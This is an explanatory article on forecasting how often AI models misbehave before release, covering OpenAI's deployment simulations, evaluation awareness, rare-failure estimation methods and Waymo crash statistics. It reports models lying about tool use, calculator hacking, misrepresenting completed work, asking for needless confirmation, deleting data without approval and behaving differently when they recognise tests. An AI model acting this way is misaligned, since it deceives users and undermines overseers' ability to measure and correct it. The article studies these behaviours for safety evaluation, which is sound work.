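Across 60 forecasts, one for each category and release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the observed rate. The best-known error figures come from OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5 and adds that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. The paper reports an average error of 1.75 across the three releases and an error of 21 for the worst GPT-5.4 forecast.

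These results should be compared with a no-change forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. GPT-5.4, for example, presented uncertain information as certain about 50 times as often as it produced extremist content, and the gap was even wider with GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

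The two methods went wrong in different places, as some of the GPT-5.4 categories show. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
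| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and GPT-5.2's record would have given no warning of the increase. The simulation did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. It forecast a large fall in this behaviour, which instead became three times as common. Chance can't explain the error, because a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the true rate but only three or four at the forecast rate.

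For GPT-5.4, all five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of 2 were too low. Underestimates are worse than overestimates when a company is deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### The simulation against no change

Before looking at the results, the researchers had chosen a test that takes account of how many replies each rate is based on. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the forecast's loss is

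L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher.

If the two methods were equally good, the difference in any category would be equally likely to favour either. The researchers therefore flipped the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination and counted how often the resulting average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did. This happened in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

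A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine this result, because the loss depends on absolute numbers. Fabricated facts counted most against the simulation, and lying about tools counted most in its favour. The simulation comes out ahead if we leave out fabricated facts, but remains slightly behind if we leave out calculator hacking instead.

Williams and colleagues note that the simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. They attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which matters most when the true rate hardly changes. I would not give the eight out of 11 much weight, because selecting the categories that changed is bound to make a no-change forecast look bad. Still, developers have more reason to worry about those categories,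 and a no-change forecast can never predict a rise.

### Were these really forecasts?

In its announcement, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, which means that the researchers put them on public record in advance. According to the paper, the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes can't have influenced the new forecasts.

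After looking at the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. One was in how they had converted results on difficult prompts into rates. The other was GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had recorded as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse in both comparisons, and they reported the corrected results. The p-values changed as follows, with lower values being better for the simulation:

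| Version | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release therefore didn't clearly beat either alternative. The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

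Forecasts from the difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage because they relied on a formula fitted to only three earlier models. For each category, the researchers fitted the line log q = α log x + β, where x is the failure rate on the prompts and q is the real-world rate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

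### An imperfect replica or different conversations?

A simulation can go wrong because the replica of ChatGPT isn't accurate, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations, which they could do only after the release. Let F be the original forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate in this second simulation and P the rate in real use. Then

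F/P = (F/S) × (S/P)

F, S and P all come from the same model. F/S measures the effect of the changed conversations, because F and S come from the same replica, and S/P measures the effect of the replica, because S and P come from the same conversations. The two errors can partly cancel. If the replica halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low.

For GPT-5.4, the replica caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replica, the biggest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

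This is encouraging for the method, since software is easier to fix than a change in what people ask. But the conversations had little chance to change, because releases were only a few months apart and the product stayed broadly the same. The result doesn't show that replaying old conversations would still work after a major new feature is added, since those conversations can't include anyone using it.

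The researchers also measured how much the rates changed from week to week while the same model was in use. This variation was typically larger than the typical difference between successive models, although the biggest differences were between models. OpenAI was changing system prompts during these periods, so changes in what users asked may not have been the only cause. The researchers had sampled conversations from the previous model's whole period of use, and they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

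### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

A forecaster can estimate rates only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of, so the method's third step, searching for new kinds, matters as much as estimating the rates. Calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT that the researchers know of from the period, first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance.

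For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies should contain about 20 examples, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The search found nothing new, which supports the prediction if the search never misses a behaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they tested the search.

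OpenAI adds in the announcement that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need other methods.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, tests will underestimate its misbehaviour after release, and a larger test will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

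Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They first gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the chains of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. The third measure was "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

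| | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model states that its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

All three rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The model classified 5.1% of simulated transcripts as tests, almost the same percentage as for real ones. Many of its mistakes with real transcripts involved people who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork.

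The near-perfect recognition of conventional tests doesn't by itself show that the tests are misleading, because a model can recognise an exam question without answering it any differently. The fresh copy had also been asked to look for signs of a test, and it found obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The other two measures are more worrying because nobody had prompted the model to think about testing. In the alignment tests, its awareness also seemed to influence its decisions more often than in the simulations.

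The simulation has an advantage over conventional tests even where its forecasts are no better than assuming misbehaviour rates won't change, because it shows how the new model behaves in situations that look real to it.

### Agents that use tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over the internet, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Developers usually can't restore that state. They also can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it could cause the harm they are trying to forecast.

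Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The second model could run harmless commands on the copy and report the true result.

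The researchers then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, so by then it was practically guessing. This test used only one language model as the judge, and the result came after eight rounds of improving both the simulator and the judge. A more direct check is to compare simulated rates of misaligned behaviour with known ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in simulation, its rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

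OpenAI has used this method for each of its next three major releases. In the simulation for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model, so the method correctly forecast a rise that a no-change forecast would have missed.

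OpenAI ran 54,218 tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a 53% reduction. Because so few attempts were flagged, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Evaluation awareness complicates this result. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The 0.76% figure isn't directly comparable because that traffic came from several models. OpenAI gives more weight to a test in which a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, but the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test doesn't directly show whether Astra could tell them apart. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness, Astra still had about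 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the awareness expressed in Astra's reasoning doesn't explain the difference, though unexpressed awareness still could.

The problem may be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's safety overview, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Forecasts that nobody could check

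OpenAI also publishes forecasts for ChatGPT in its system cards. In April 2026, it estimated that, without other safeguards, 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. In July, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.0086%.

The July simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the apparent improvement must come from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades the replies. The company acknowledges that such changes prevented it from fairly comparing the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's observed rates, and it promises to make such comparisons a priority in future. Step 5 of the method depends on step 4, freezing the measurement, which is hard to do when engineers are improving the system between releases.

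The GPT-5.6 card reports how well the new replica works. When GPT-5.5 answered again in its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large to be. These figures measure only the replica, not the effect of changed conversations, so they shouldn't be read as the error of a forecast.

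OpenAI compared one simulation with another to reduce the replica's influence. If the replica makes both models look 30% too safe, the ratio between them is still right. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that misrepresenting completed work would fall by about 30%. It treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two of the changes it reported may well be noise.

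### Forecasts by outsiders

Independent researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. The participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This accuracy is modest, but outsiders don't know the previous model's rates, so they can't simply predict that rates will stay the same.

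Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models and found larger errors. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. The method reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though nobody in 2023 could have seen that behaviour. It worked worst for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. That isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

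Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing that the model had doubts.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. In 53 of the 55 possible pairs, both methods ranked the two models in the same order.

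The agreement is surprising because WildChat consists largely of everyday requests. It may mean that ordinary lapses predict serious ones well. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less welcome explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary lapses too. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Checking whether the ranking holds in real use would require the other developers' private logs, and Williams and colleagues encourage those developers to make the comparison themselves.

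## How can failures too rare to show up in testing be forecast?

OpenAI's deployment simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that answers a billion messages a day could produce thousands of such failures daily, so developers also need to forecast failures they have never seen. They can extrapolate from near misses in their tests, or deliberately make the system fail more often and then correct the estimate for the higher failure rate.

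### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 3,000 typical requests and it doesn't fail once. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a rate just below that would still mean almost 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

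If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in ten million uses, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. The same arithmetic determines how many miles driverless cars must cover to establish their crash rate.

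Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Engineers had hoped to reach the target by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. That works only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could establish this without an equally infeasible amount of testing.

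In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London calculated the chance that a program with no failures so far will keep running without one. If we start with no idea of the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. They concluded that other evidence, such as the developers' record with similar programs, could raise confidence in the program only modestly.

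These limits apply to tests that record only success or failure. Developers can learn more about a language model by sending it the same request many times and measuring how often the reply is bad. Two requests that both got a safe reply the first time may have failure probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in a billion.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, call this number a request's elicitation probability. It is the probability, p, that the request produces a specified behaviour when the model answers it. Their method uses the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more requests:

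1. Draw requests at random from the kind the system will receive, for example 1,000 of them.
2. Estimate p for each one. A developer can sample many replies and count the bad ones. If the behaviour is one exact reply, it is cheaper to multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to each token of that reply.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
4. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest score has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the second highest 2 in 1,000, and so on. Plot the logarithm of these frequencies against the scores and fit a straight line.
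5. Extend the line to the frequency of interest, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests | Score of the worst request | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

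The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 requests lie roughly between the first two rows, and the last two rows are forecasts. If the developer had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 requests, it would probably have seen no failures. But if the line continues to fit, 100,000 requests should produce about six failures, and one of the 100,000 will fail about every fifth time someone sends it.

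The conversion to scores prevents impossible forecasts, since every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century. The highest values in large samples from many different distributions settle into one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

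log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is an assumption about the model and the requests, and the theory doesn't guarantee it. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the scaling laws that forecast a model's loss, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

The same line also gives the share of requests whose elicitation probability is above some threshold. A forecaster can use the whole set of probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure among n requests, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single request is especially likely to cause a failure.

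The result is still an aggregate forecast, because it doesn't show which request will be the worst.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for harmful information on each of 19 topics, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful reply. They then divided the requests into small test sets and larger sets that represented deployment.

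When the worst of 90,000 requests was forecast from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts of extremely small probabilities were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The baseline for comparison was a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the requests in the test, which amounts to a log-normal distribution. It extrapolates from typical requests instead of the extreme ones. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. In forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given probability, the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand, compared with about 6 for the Gumbel method.

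Most of these tests counted only one exact wording as a failure, although a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each request and counted any reply that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When every request in the test had an elicitation probability below 50% but a request in the larger set exceeded it, the method correctly forecast this 75% of the time.

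Jones and colleagues also tested requests that didn't come from an adversary. Companies give a model different system prompts for different jobs, and an unlucky prompt might make it behave badly. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, for assistants in areas such as law and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether it would resist being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in a real task.

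In all of the experiments, the researchers forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because they had to be able to check the result. Forecasting from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. The researchers also drew the test and deployment requests from the same distribution, whereas real adversaries change their requests when the first ones fail.

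### Why the forecasts are usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the error of the Gumbel method into parts:

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G

All the terms are in units of the score. T is the error from fitting a line to only a few points, C comes from any bend in the true curve, and G comes from a rare type of failure that the test missed.

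T is positive on average even if the true curve is straight. The ten highest scores in a test depend partly on luck, and the fitting procedure tends to turn their scatter into a line that is too steep. Schwarzer and Niekum's figures for ten scores imply that the line is about a third too steep on average. In the example above, the average forecast score for 100,000 requests, based on a test of 1,000, would correspond to a probability of about 35% instead of 19%. The excess steepness also explains why Jones and colleagues found that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

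C can have either sign. The forecast will be too high if the highest scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on several properties of real conversations from WildChat, including reply length and toxicity as rated by a classifier. They used samples of 5,000 conversations to forecast the most extreme value among 50,000. The forecasts ranged from too low to much too high depending on the property, so no single correction would fix them all. For example, a straight line can forecast a toxicity rating above the maximum possible.

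The most dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, which can happen when a test misses a rare kind of request. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 uses a trick that almost always works on the model. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such request, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. The developer would then forecast a worst case of 19% or 35%, when the true figure would be close to 100%. The developer couldn't detect this from the ten highest scores, because they all come from ordinary requests. For the same reason, correcting the forecast for its past errors can't solve the problem. A developer could search for such tricks, but finding one doesn't show how often users will send it.

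### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecasts more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a pool of requests into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small set and measure its error in predicting the worst scores in the large set. Then they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the squared error.

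The simplest version of this training often made models more predictable by increasing their true risk. The forecasts tend to be too high, so this was an easy way to make them accurate. The researchers therefore block any adjustment that would increase the risk of a request.

Researchers tested the training on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model whose system prompt contained a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the requests contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 for training the model directly to keep passwords secret. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, but the direct training changed the model's ordinary replies more than 100 times as much.

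In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the forecast error about as much as direct training did, 14-fold compared with 15-fold. When the researchers also corrected both sets of forecasts for their past errors, the new training did better than direct training, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. With Qwen3-8B, about 13 times the size of the first model, the training reduced the forecast error by a factor of only 1.4. The forecasts for this model were more accurate before training, so there was less to gain, but the error after training was still much larger than the small model's. In both main experiments, the training pool included examples of the rare type of failure, so the results don't show that the training would help with a type nobody has thought of, which is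 where a developer would need it most.

### Making rare failures common

The methods so far require a good estimate of each request's elicitation probability, which can take many replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful reply.

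They reduce the number of replies with importance sampling, a long-established statistical technique. It uses a modified model that fails more often and gives each of its failures a weight that corrects for the modification. With k replies from the modified model, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] h(x)

Here x is a reply, p(x) is the probability that the original model would produce it, and q(x) is the probability that the modified model would. The judge's verdict h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

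Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the modified model gives one half the time. In 500 replies, the original would usually produce no failures, while the modified model would produce about 250. If each of those 250 failures were 5,000 times less likely under the original, each would have a weight of 0.0002. The estimated failure rate for the original would then be 250 × 0.0002/500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000.

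To build the modified model, Angell and colleagues calculate the average difference between the original's internal values on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of it while the model writes. To keep the replies close to what the original might write, they mix the two models' token probabilities and switch back to the original after a certain number of tokens. An automatic search finds the best settings. Their estimates were as accurate as those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times as many replies, both for harmful replies and for milder faults such as flattery and invented facts.

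Importance sampling fails if the modified model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce. Suppose half of the original's harmful replies are blunt and half are polite, but the modified model writes almost only blunt ones. Most estimates will then be about half the true value. Occasionally a polite reply will appear, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. Long replies make this worse because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 5% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token reply differs from 1 by a factor of about 17,000.

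Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also object that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build their modified model. For very rare failures, those examples may be as hard to find as the probability is to estimate. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model using a signal that shows how close it is to failing, even before it has failed once. During training, they monitor how uneven the weights become and pull the copy back towards the original when necessary.

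*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, describes a method that does not require modifying the model. The researchers repeatedly make small random changes to a text, favour changes that raise a chosen score, and correct for this preference at the end. Their experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none. They attribute this to the small changes, which seldom lead from ordinary text to an isolated kind of failure.

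*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses extrapolation instead of weighting. Pernice and Aranguri blend Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with a variant whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line as the share of the original model grows. If the rate were 10% with a 60% share, 1% with 70% and 0.1% with 80%, extending the line would give 0.001% for the original model alone.

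| | Models tested | Gain over plain sampling | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | 10–20 times fewer replies, for probabilities around 1 in 10,000 | The model's parameters and examples of the failure |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Over 800 times less computation on average, for probabilities below 1 in 10 million | The model's parameters and a signal of how close it is to failing |
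| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Up to 30 times fewer replies | A less safe variant and a straight-line trend |

These gains aren't directly comparable. Plain sampling needs ten times as many replies whenever a failure becomes ten times rarer, so any method that copes with rare events will show a larger gain over plain sampling when the events are rarer. The factor of 800 also comes from simple events, such as whether a certain token appears, which Yang and colleagues chose because they could verify the true probabilities. For the rarest of these events, the error at the 95th percentile was still a factor of about 16. Judging whether a reply is harmful is harder than checking for a token and adds further errors.

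The factor of 30 measures something narrower. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts and tested how well each method could identify the ones it complied with at least once in 100,000. They scored this by AUROC, which would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. Their method also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew replies directly from the variant that doesn't refuse, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to improve the estimates.

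### From one request to many

An accurate probability for one request may be a poor guide to the probability for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

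A forecast for a deployed system therefore has to cover both the requests people might send and the replies the model might give. Angell and colleagues covered both by estimating the probability of failure for 30% of the reworded requests, then using extreme value theory to forecast the highest probability among the remaining 70%. The forecasts were close, and the method avoided the shortcut of counting only one exact reply as a failure. But the test was easy, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both.

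Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier applied importance sampling to the inputs. They used very small models that always choose the most probable token, so all the uncertainty came from the input. For random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, they estimated how often a model would produce a particular token. They used about 4 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

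Importance sampling worked best. It samples more heavily from inputs that make the target token more likely, so it depends on a search for failures and can't give a useful estimate if the search finds none. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the target token. This did better than plain sampling and didn't require finding any examples of the failure. It could help with a model that misbehaves only on a secret signal that a search might never find. The evidence so far covers only single tokens, but the failures that worry developers usually involve many tokens.

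Wu and Hilton also needed a suitable way to score the estimates, since the Brier score hardly distinguishes between tiny probabilities. They used a penalty that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

D = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimates do more harm than overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a broader family of such penalties for the same purpose.

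That paper also estimates how often rare events happen in a different way, by splitting them into a chain of likelier steps. If a tenth of requests produce a long reply, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, then 1 request in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. A researcher can estimate each fraction from a modest sample by taking requests that passed the previous step and varying them.

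Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use such a chain to study excessively long replies. Their method requires only sending requests and reading the answers, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models, and they tried it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As few as 200 requests were enough for an estimate. However, they generate the requests from random numbers and the vocabulary of another language model to make the calculation possible, and the estimated probabilities vary substantially with the choice of that model. They present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

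## What do the records of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis have a long public record of physical failures because US companies must report their crashes to the federal government. One company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate and check whether it held in later periods and new cities.

### How many miles are enough?

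In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the public began to use the cars.

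By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It was adding almost 4 million a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. But that distance is enough for the calculation only if nobody dies. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them, according to *Data*, a 2026 news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and any further death would raise it again. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistical test of fatalities.

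The calculation also assumes that the cars and the way people use them stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in an exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo has changed its software and the streets it drives on. It usually pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison.

Injuries are common enough that comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers takes far fewer miles. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet that was no safer would have only a 2% chance of driving a million miles without one.

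### Waymo's crash rates

In September 2026, Waymo published figures that compare its cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
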